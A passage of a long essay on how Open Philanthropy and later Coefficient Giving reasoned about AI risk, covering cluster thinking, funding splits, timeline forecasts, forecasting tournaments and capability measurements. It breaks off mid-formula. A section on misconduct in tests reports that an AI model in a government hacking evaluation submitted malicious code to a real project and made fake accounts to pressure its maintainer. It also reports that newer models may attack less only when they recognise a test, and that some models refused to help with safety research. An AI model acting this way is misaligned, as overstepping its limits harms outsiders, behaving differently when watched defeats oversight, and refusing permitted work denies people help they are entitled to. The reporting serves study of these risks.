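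Karnofsky now believed that no academic field was responsible for the question, so nobody qualified as an expert on it. Alexander's reasoning about convincing arguments also applies to silence. If AI researchers would have ignored the case for AI risk whether or not it was sound, their silence was no evidence against it. Karnofsky had treated the lack of endorsements as the most important fact about the institute, but he could learn very little from it.

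Other considerations also influenced him. He came to think that reinforcement learning (training by reward) might make agents easier to build than tools. He also found that leading people at the institute and in Oxford generally gave positive reasons for thinking that the scenarios they feared had at least a 1 or 10 per cent chance of happening, and did not rely on infinitesimal probabilities.

Karnofsky's reading of history made him less suspicious of arguments that rest on reasoning alone. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used fairly simple logic to reach conclusions that repelled many of his contemporaries, including support for women's equality and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. Karnofsky had expected such a thinker to have often been badly wrong, but couldn't find clear cases. This is suggestive at best, since people still read Bentham partly because so many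 of his conclusions were later accepted. To check against this selection effect, Karnofsky looked for famous scientists who had gone wrong outside their own fields, and found fewer than he expected.

Karnofsky thought a change in his social circle had played a relatively minor part in shifting his views. He shared a house with Beckstead, who was much closer to the effective altruism community than he was. But Karnofsky's old view implied that he would move towards conventional opinion as he learned more, and the opposite had happened.

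He was still unwilling to bet on a strange idea that he hadn't investigated thoroughly, but he would now spend more time investigating such ideas. He would also need less evidence before concluding that experts had ignored an argument rather than refuted it. He hoped to recognise similar causes faster in future. He said that his reasons were "far from conclusive" and that a reader who still held his former view might be perfectly reasonable.

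### The decision of 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. The case depended on how soon AI might transform the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) made two claims about this with different levels of confidence, which a single figure of 10 per cent would not have shown. He thought transformative AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, and considered this estimate moderately robust. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 per cent or more.

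He started with expert opinion. In the survey he found most useful, leading AI researchers estimated when there would be a 10 per cent chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he suspected that most of them had answered off the cuff, so he gave more weight to long discussions with three technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were close friends of his and early in their careers. Together with three other young researchers, they listed the main abilities that AI still lacked and possible ways to produce them. They found nothing that clearly required decades of trial and error, and their combined opinions pointed to a chance of 10 per cent or more.

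Outsiders could not check this because the discussions were private, and Karnofsky admitted that his post would not convince many people. But he explained why he no longer thought of the argument as a mugging. His investigation could have come out differently, for example if the advisers had produced a much longer list of missing abilities. He also did not simply say 10 per cent whenever he was unsure. He gave 5 per cent or less to the prediction that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, although before investigating he might have found the two predictions about equally likely.

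The companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained the decision. Karnofsky already thought the cause important and neglected, but he had long doubted that money could help. He changed his mind after learning of technical problems that people could already study, such as how to stop a system from tampering with the signal that rewards it. He was committing senior staff time more than money, since few good grants were ready to make. He called the decision a bet, and it fits the exception he made in 2014 for promising ideas that are probably wrong in their current form.

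Karnofsky's staff looked for critics by asking 35 AI researchers for a conversation, and spoke with 25. Most of those who had a view were supportive, though few had thought much about the subject. A few well-known researchers who were probably very sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations were a real but incomplete test. Karnofsky listed the danger of an echo chamber among his reservations. At the time he didn't think a catastrophic accident was very likely overall, and he wrote that the enormous stakes more than made up for a discount to 10 per cent. That step is ordinary expected value reasoning. He had been cautious in the earlier work, which convinced him that 10 per cent was more than a guess.

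Open Philanthropy initially gave small sums to work on AI risk. By October 2016 it had given about $7.5 million, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and $5.5 million of that went to a new centre led by Russell at Berkeley.

### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy now had staff working on AI, farm animals and several other causes whose supporters disagreed about nearly everything that would determine how to split the money. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines a "worldview" as a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview that seems highly plausible.

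He began with the case against it. GiveWell estimated at the time that malaria nets could save a year of life for about $100. A dollar spent on campaigns against battery cages could spare 200 hens, and if each got two years that were 25 per cent better, this came to

200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 years of hen life,

or one for every cent. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's must conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good as the nets. Someone who thinks that hens don't matter must conclude that they do none. The true ratio is very unlikely to make the two equally good, so a funder who wants the highest expected value seems bound to pick one and give it everything.

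Karnofsky's first answer was that the money would have diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as AI or farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews and $1 billion to spend. A grant of $100 million does five units of good under the best worldview and one unit under each of the others. Putting all the money into the best one yields 2 × 5 = 10 units, while spreading it evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14.

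This argument for diversification only works if the worldviews are fairly close in value. If the best one is k times as good as each of the others, concentrating yields 2k and spreading yields k + 9, so concentrating wins whenever k is more than nine. The hen campaigns are either 10,000 times as good as the nets or worthless, and some longtermists claim far larger ratios. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument fails when the gap is that wide. But he tended to see the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable in value, for reasons he found hard to model and described as something like cluster thinking. The arithmetic therefore supports diversification only for someone who already doesn't take the largest claims literally.

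Another of Karnofsky's arguments doesn't require comparing the worldviews. If people with different values had to agree how to use money before they knew which of them would have it, they might promise that whoever ended up rich would support everyone's favourite cause up to the point of diminishing returns. By his figures, the rich person's own cause would achieve half as much as it could have, and the others would gain a great deal. He also saw practical benefits in supporting many causes, because staff with experience in them could change direction if the funder changed its mind, and could advise donors who disagreed with it.

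In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) applied the idea to Open Philanthropy's budget. He described a long-termist worldview and two near-termist ones, one that counts only people and one that also counts animals. Open Philanthropy would give each worldview a share of the money and spend that share by the worldview's own standards.

He had come to doubt that there was a neutral scale for comparing the worldviews. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a chicken matters 1 per cent as much as a person, and a 50 per cent chance that it doesn't matter. The average is 0.5 per cent, so helping 300,000 chickens is like helping 1,500 people, and is better than helping 1,000. But the funder could instead fix the value of a chicken. A person is then worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, say a billion. The average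 is about 500 million, so helping the 1,000 people is far better. The funder gets opposite answers from the same doubts, depending on whether the value of a person or a chicken is fixed.

Dividing the money by credence, as Chappell recommends, avoids the problem because each worldview's share depends on how plausible the funder finds it, not on how much its supporters claim is at stake. In effect, the credence rule sandboxes a whole worldview the way a cluster thinker sandboxes an argument.

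Open Philanthropy never followed the credence rule strictly. Karnofsky also wanted to consider how much was at stake under each worldview, and to give a worldview extra money when an unusually good opportunity arose under it. Moskovitz and Tuna, whose money it was, would have the final say. Karnofsky expected to recommend that at least half of the money go to the long-termist buckets and about 10 per cent to "straightforward charity", which mostly meant GiveWell's recommendations.

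Open Philanthropy's caution kept the long-termist worldview from receiving all of the funding, but still left it with the largest share. It may also have made AI grants easier to approve. Within a long-termist bucket, an AI safety grant had to look better than a pandemic prevention grant, but no longer had to look better than malaria nets, so a grantmaker did not have to defend Bostrom's numbers to colleagues who distrusted them.

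### Biological anchors and the most important century

Open Philanthropy intended to put so much money behind one worldview that it had good reason to examine it closely. It gave researchers a year or more for each major question, and outside experts reviewed the results before publication. This programme produced Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and Cotra's 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, usually known as "biological anchors".

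Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and then when somebody would be able to afford it. Nobody had built such a system, so she used the human brain as a guide. Her lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs in the first 32 years of life, which is about 10²⁴ operations if it performs about 10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds. Her highest was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution, which she put at roughly 10⁴¹ operations. The anchors in between were based on how much training an artificial neural network of about the brain's size might need. She weighted each anchor and projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, how quickly algorithms would improve and how much developers would be willing to spend. Her median date was about 2050.

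The anchors are very far apart. If the computation that developers could afford grew tenfold every three years, a system that needed 10⁴¹ operations would arrive 51 years after one that needed 10²⁴. Cotra's weights on the anchors therefore matter a great deal, and they were judgement calls. Using several anchors resembles cluster thinking, but all of them assume that computation is the main limit on AI, so they would all fail if that assumption were wrong.

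Yudkowsky thought the comparison with biology was useless for predicting dates, and published a long critique in 2021. Kokotajlo thought Cotra's report was the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He replaced the inputs he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that people start with an intuition and look for numbers to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his mind. Both could be right. A model that can give 2030 or 2050 is a poor reason to believe either date, but it did let two people who disagreed by 20 years see which inputs caused the disagreement. Karnofsky had recommended using sequence thinking in this way.

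The median also has a narrower meaning than it seems to, because Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or by 20 to 30 per cent a year. AI could replace a great many researchers, or escape human control, before growth reached that rate, so the report's median of 2050 is not an estimate of when the danger would begin.

Karnofsky brought this research to a wider audience in 2021 with a blog series, "The Most Important Century". Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, said the series set out part of the worldview behind the longtermist team's grants. Karnofsky estimated a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2060, according to Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*. He argued that AI could speed up science so much that this century would shape everything afterwards.

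That is a very strange claim, and regression to normality would count heavily against it. Karnofsky's reply was that we already live in strange times. If the economy kept growing at 2 per cent a year, then in 8,200 years it would be

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth at a rate that feels normal to us must therefore be a brief episode in history. This weakens the objection that nothing so dramatic could happen in our time. But it gives no reason to expect a sudden acceleration, because growth might just slow down, a possibility that Karnofsky accepted.

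### The dispute of December 2025

Yudkowsky believed that this careful work had done harm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he argued that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had overestimated how long AI would take to arrive and underestimated the chance that it would cause ruin. He also argued that these beliefs had determined where the money went and kept saner views from getting attention. His main examples were Cotra's median of 2050 and Carlsmith's 5 per cent. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that his institute's chances of funding would depend on the outlook these two reports represented.

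He compared the situation to a sinking ship. Someone is shouting at the passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few are starting to listen. Then a man in an expensive suit announces that, according to his own expert analysis, there is a 10 per cent chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within the next week. He is also warning the passengers, but he has made staying on deck seem respectable.

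Yudkowsky asked for evidence that he was wrong. He wanted to see that people who expected AI sooner, or thought ruin more likely, had controlled substantial funding or had Open Philanthropy's public support. Dissent inside the organisation did not count. The funding or support also had to predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because he thought short timelines had since become respectable.

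The replies about Oxford gave specific figures. In 2017 Ord's median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI was 15 years away. That year eight members of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, drew curves of their beliefs about when it would arrive, without seeing one another's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a middle value of 2034. This is good evidence against the claim that Oxford's effective altruists as a group expected AI in 30 years or more. However, the answers varied by 55 years, Bostrom did not take part, and none of these people decided how Open Philanthropy spent its money. Ord also put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent, which was exactly Yudkowsky's threshold.

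Staff answered the charge about grants in the same discussion. One had the impression that most of the AI safety money went to projects aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Many staff thought a grant could do more good in those scenarios. A grantmaker whose median estimate for AI's arrival is 2050 could therefore reasonably design most grants for AI that arrives much earlier. For example, if there is only a 20 per cent chance that AI arrives within 15 years, but a grant made today would do five times as much good in that case, the early scenario contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the grant's expected value and the later ones contribute 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

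Another respondent had thought Carlsmith's estimate was silly at the time, and believed that most people who made grants because of AI risk had higher estimates. Karnofsky wrote in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. However, he wrote this too late for it to count in Yudkowsky's test.

One person's account partly supports both sides. They remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. The speakers feared that others would conclude that AI was important and get involved without believing it was dangerous. If such confidentiality was common, insiders could truthfully say they had acted on short timelines, while outsiders saw only the more cautious public reports.

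Some readers defended the reports as honest attempts to work out the truth in public. Yudkowsky agreed that the people involved had been earnest, but thought they had underestimated how hard it is to keep one's beliefs from drifting towards what funders and friends find acceptable. He wrote that there are "higher things to aspire to in life besides earnest error". His explanation is difficult to test, because on his account any tolerance of dissent at Open Philanthropy is not evidence against it, and any later shift by staff towards his view can be put down to fashion.

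Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016 because of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and planned in 2018 to give long-termist causes at least half its money. Cotra's report came out in 2020 and Carlsmith's in 2021, so neither can explain those earlier choices. The reports may have influenced which organisations got money afterwards and how worried other people allowed themselves to be. Showing this would require knowing what Open Philanthropy would have funded if its researchers had published a median forecast of 2035 and a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. A list of grants isn't enough to establish that, because it doesn't include which forecast a grantmaker had in mind. The other evidence is mostly the recollections of staff defending their own decisions and of a critic whose institute had wanted the money.

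The evidence is better for the years before 2015, because Karnofsky described how he misread the experts' silence. Caution about arguments clearly delayed him. It is uncertain how much harm the delay did, since he could still find few grants ready to make in 2016, though that may have been partly because nobody had funded the field's growth.

### Where the money goes now

Spending on AI has grown greatly since then. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for funders and grant seekers in the field, estimates that Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, across 226 public grants and excluding unpublished ones. That is more than fifty times what the organisation had given in total by October 2016. The bulletin forecasts about $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, joined to research global health and was once a bit sceptical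 of the focus on AI, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

Coefficient Giving no longer writes about AI as though its grants were speculative bets. The website of *Project Tailwind*, its September 2026 call for people to start new AI safety organisations, states that "The world is not ready for transformative AI." *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Another $68 million over three years is for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. This funding pays for evidence as well as safety, and that evidence could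 in principle show that the funder has been too worried. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment appeal, describes a shortage of people who can find and check projects, with tens of billions of dollars waiting.

Coefficient Giving has also continued to diversify. In July 2026, GiveWell announced in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that Coefficient Giving had committed $1 billion. The two sums are not directly comparable, but a funder that supported only the causes with the largest claimed stakes would not have given GiveWell anything.

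The echo chamber that Karnofsky worried about has become harder to avoid. Coefficient Giving's money has come overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna, but The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the next wave of donations would come from people who own shares in two leading AI companies, whose systems the grantees examine. If the shares fell, less money would be available for independent checks on AI, whether or not the danger had changed.

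Karnofsky and Cotra, who wrote the cautions, now work more closely with AI. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and now works at Anthropic, which two of his three advisers from 2016 helped found. Cotra is now at METR, which tests AI systems.

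## Forecasting records and observed AI behaviour

Karnofsky based his case for cluster thinking partly on Philip Tetlock's research on expert judgement. Tetlock, a psychologist, spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate than most of these forecasters. How the forecasters thought affected their accuracy more than their qualifications or political opinions, which made little difference.

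Tetlock took the terms "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had divided writers into those who know one big thing and those who know many things. Hedgehogs explained many events by the same big idea and made confident predictions. Foxes combined several ideas, worried about evidence that didn't fit, and qualified their predictions. The foxes were better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

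Tetlock's foxes resemble cluster thinkers, and a chain of reasoning about AI that ends in extinction looks like a hedgehog's forecast. But Tetlock compared people who already thought differently, so he couldn't show that a hedgehog would improve by imitating a fox, and he did not test a cap on the weight of uncertain arguments. Hedgehogs also made some of the boldest correct predictions, along with many that were badly wrong, which is close to what Wiblin expected of sequence thinkers.

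### The tournament of 2022

Tetlock later ran the tournaments that identified the superforecasters. From June to October 2022, he and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group of superforecasters or specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's reasoning. They could win money for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the longest-range forecasts, they also rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

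The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. For extinction caused by nuclear war, they were 0.55 per cent and 0.074 per cent. The paper reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points, but in both cases the specialists' median was between seven and eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Participants who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, so part of the gap on AI may come from a general difference in how people approach disasters.

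Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts. Several participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates, and by then no longer clearly remembered the reasons for the original forecast. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

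The specialists were not a neutral sample either, since 42 per cent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, the organisers found that people estimated extinction risk as about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the specialists had already thought through their views and the superforecasters were more used to probabilities. A reader replied that this did not show how much smaller the effect was. Even a small fraction of the effect found in the public survey would matter when the dispute is between estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

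### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
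| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is the hardest case for anyone who relies on precedent. In 2022 no computer had come close to a gold medal, so such a forecaster had good reason to say that none would for years. People with an inside view of the technology did better, but they still put the chance of the result below one in eleven.

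Participants also predicted how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by the end of 2024. Both groups' medians were in the tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, and its chief executive later said it had cost more than $100 million. The forecasts were therefore out of date before the tournament ended, less because participants failed to foresee later developments than because OpenAI had not yet disclosed this information. An outside view is limited by the public record, which in AI can lag by many months.

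As a test between the two groups, the results in the table favour the specialists by perhaps three to one. The specialists' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters' for the olympiad and between two and four times for each of the three benchmarks. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1, which is far too strong because the results share a cause. AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected, so the four results are better read as one surprise.

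The specialists' advantage disappears on other subjects. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines captured about a thirtieth as much carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters predicted, and a sixtieth as much as the specialists did. Specialists may expect more of new technology, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the questions whose outcomes were known, the two groups were about equally accurate.

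The overall scores partly support cluster thinking. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But it was no more accurate than extending the current trend, and taking a median cannot remove an error that most participants share.

The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on extinction to trust. They found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction by 2100.

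### Why the two camps disagree

In April and May 2023 the institute recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, and gave them eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff helped find the worried participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. At the start the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 per cent. At the end the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent.

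The two groups disagreed even though the median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics thought it 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the worried group thought it 88 per cent likely. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

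The groups also began from different precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted help anyone predict the future. This difference, which appeared in the participants' explanations of their forecasts, is very close to Karnofsky's distinction.

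Readers disagreed about how to interpret this. One pointed out that people who predict a break with history have to give an argument, while people who predict more of the same can cite the record, so the worried group's reliance on theory may not reflect how they generally reason. Another replied that their argument was still doubtful, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is too weak to be an exception. That is a fair reason for outsiders to give the argument less weight, but it is weaker evidence that the conclusion is false, because the superforecasters earned their records on short-run questions and later did badly on AI.

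The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would shift their views, although theory had not. Even so, the participants could expect one of the best questions to close only 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the two sides.

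### What faster progress implies about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In spring 2026 it asked them to forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This was close to both medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

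It is tempting to conclude that people who were wrong about progress must be wrong about the danger too. The next survey, in May and June 2026, allows a rough check. It asked for the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent, and if it is rapid, at 10 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Suppose, ignoring anything in between, that an expert gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and has now raised this to 80 per cent. The overall risk goes from

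0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent

to

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 per cent.

If the expert completely changes their mind about progress, their estimate of the risk a little more than doubles. That is a serious increase, but it leaves them nearer to Carlsmith than to Soares, because catastrophe also requires AI systems to turn against people and nobody to stop them in time. Fast progress affects both, mainly by leaving less time to prepare, but we cannot tell from a correct forecast of olympiad medals what an AI will want or how governments will respond.

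The old gap between experts and superforecasters has disappeared for smaller disasters. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the public. Most people who follow the subject closely now expect serious accidents, but they still disagree about whether an accident would turn into a catastrophe. Some of the panel thought that early disasters would prompt governments to act. The definition also leaves out a takeover that kills few people, which Carlsmith would count as an existential catastrophe.

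### Measurements of capability

When Karnofsky rejected the Singularity Institute's case in 2012, he had little to go on except arguments and experts' reactions. People can now observe AI systems themselves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's latest measurements of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months.

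Even people who expected rapid progress have underestimated it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written in early 2026, describes a median guess that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. This guess already allowed for some acceleration, because the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but within weeks the author considered it too low.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore robust in Karnofsky's sense, at least against this kind of error, but the individual figures are much less so.

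Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objected that the tasks are too tidy. Naam compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI handles their own staff's work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

METR found a similar weakness when it tested models' judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. So the claim that very capable AI is coming has much better support than it had in 2016, but predicting that it will soon outdo people at strategy or research still involves some extrapolation.

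### Misconduct in tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing how well AI models could hack. Some models went beyond the test and acted against people unconnected to it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off.

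Mythos 5 may have attacked partly because it mistakenly thought everyone in the test was imaginary, but that can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by replaying the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

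Other searches found such behaviour much less often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to gain such access, so a rate of four in 481 million understates the risk when it has one. Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the model could have had internet access, and three of the four incidents came from that set, or one in 47,000. In the government's test, the rate was about one run in five. The rate depends almost entirely on the model's task and the barriers it faces.

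*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* provides contrary evidence. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help with safety research.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Eight months before the July incident, three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, had argued that the case for AI doom lacked evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which predicts that AI systems will end up with alien aims and kill everyone. The three founders complained that the book relied on parables and made no prediction that anyone could test on present systems. They also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares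 dismiss a chatbot's good behaviour as learned friendliness but count its bad behaviour as support for their view.

Barnett and his co-authors compared this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. One can invent many motives for baking that have nothing to do with kindness, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence. They also noted that the book's examples of misbehaviour, which include blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery, are all very human. In their view, these examples are better evidence that AI picks up human faults than that it has alien drives.

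The critics also object to the theory itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped people to have children but produced people who use contraception. The critics reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing, which shapes values fairly predictably. They also reject the book's claim that developers will get only one try. They expect that AI systems, like Microsoft today, will for a long time be too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world, and that people can find and fix faults during that time.

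Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the demand for experiments. They argued that if the theory predicts a system will hide its aims until it is strong enough to win, both sides expect weak systems to behave well, and proof would come too late. One complained that sceptics dismiss even successful demonstrations because researchers set them up artificially. Another thought the argument about alien drives was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

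The replies show that the theory could be true without early evidence. They do not show that it is true, and a theory that fits good and bad behaviour equally well gains nothing from either. It can gain a little if it makes bad behaviour more likely than its rivals do. Suppose a reader gives the book's theory a 10 per cent chance of being right. They think an incident like the one in July had a 90 per cent chance of happening if it is right, and a 60 per cent chance if training merely leaves faults that developers can fix. After the incident they should put the theory at

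(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14 per cent.

The critics wrote that the most plausible risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, and gave flattery and gaming a reward as examples. By that standard, deceiving and attacking outsiders to finish a task is now a plausible risk too. It is still far from plotting to kill everyone, which the critics said AI systems are rarely, if ever, caught doing. Mythos 5 was trying to complete the exercise its testers had given it, and there is no sign that it sought power for a purpose of its own.

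The incident shows that a capable system can have a goal, understand a limit when asked about it, and ignore that limit while working. Carlsmith's story starts with this mechanism. It is less clear whether it would persist in stronger systems. When the British testers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, which is how the critics expect faults to disappear. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less only because they were better at recognising a test.

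### How independent is the evidence?

A cluster thinker could now list four things that point towards danger: the original argument, the measurements of progress, the misconduct in tests, and the opinions of specialists and forecasters. Karnofsky wanted several perspectives because they would not all fail together, but these four are more closely connected than they look.

The specialists in the 2022 tournament came heavily from the effective altruism community, so many had probably heard the same argument. Forecasters read METR's charts before estimating risk. The panel that surveys these forecasters grew out of a call for proposals that Cotra issued at Open Philanthropy, and she now works at METR. The British institute is outside this circle of funders, but it and Anthropic analysed the same July incident.

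None of this makes the findings wrong. It does reduce what their agreement is worth. If four equally good estimates have errors with a correlation of r, their average is as reliable as that of

4 / (1 + 3r)

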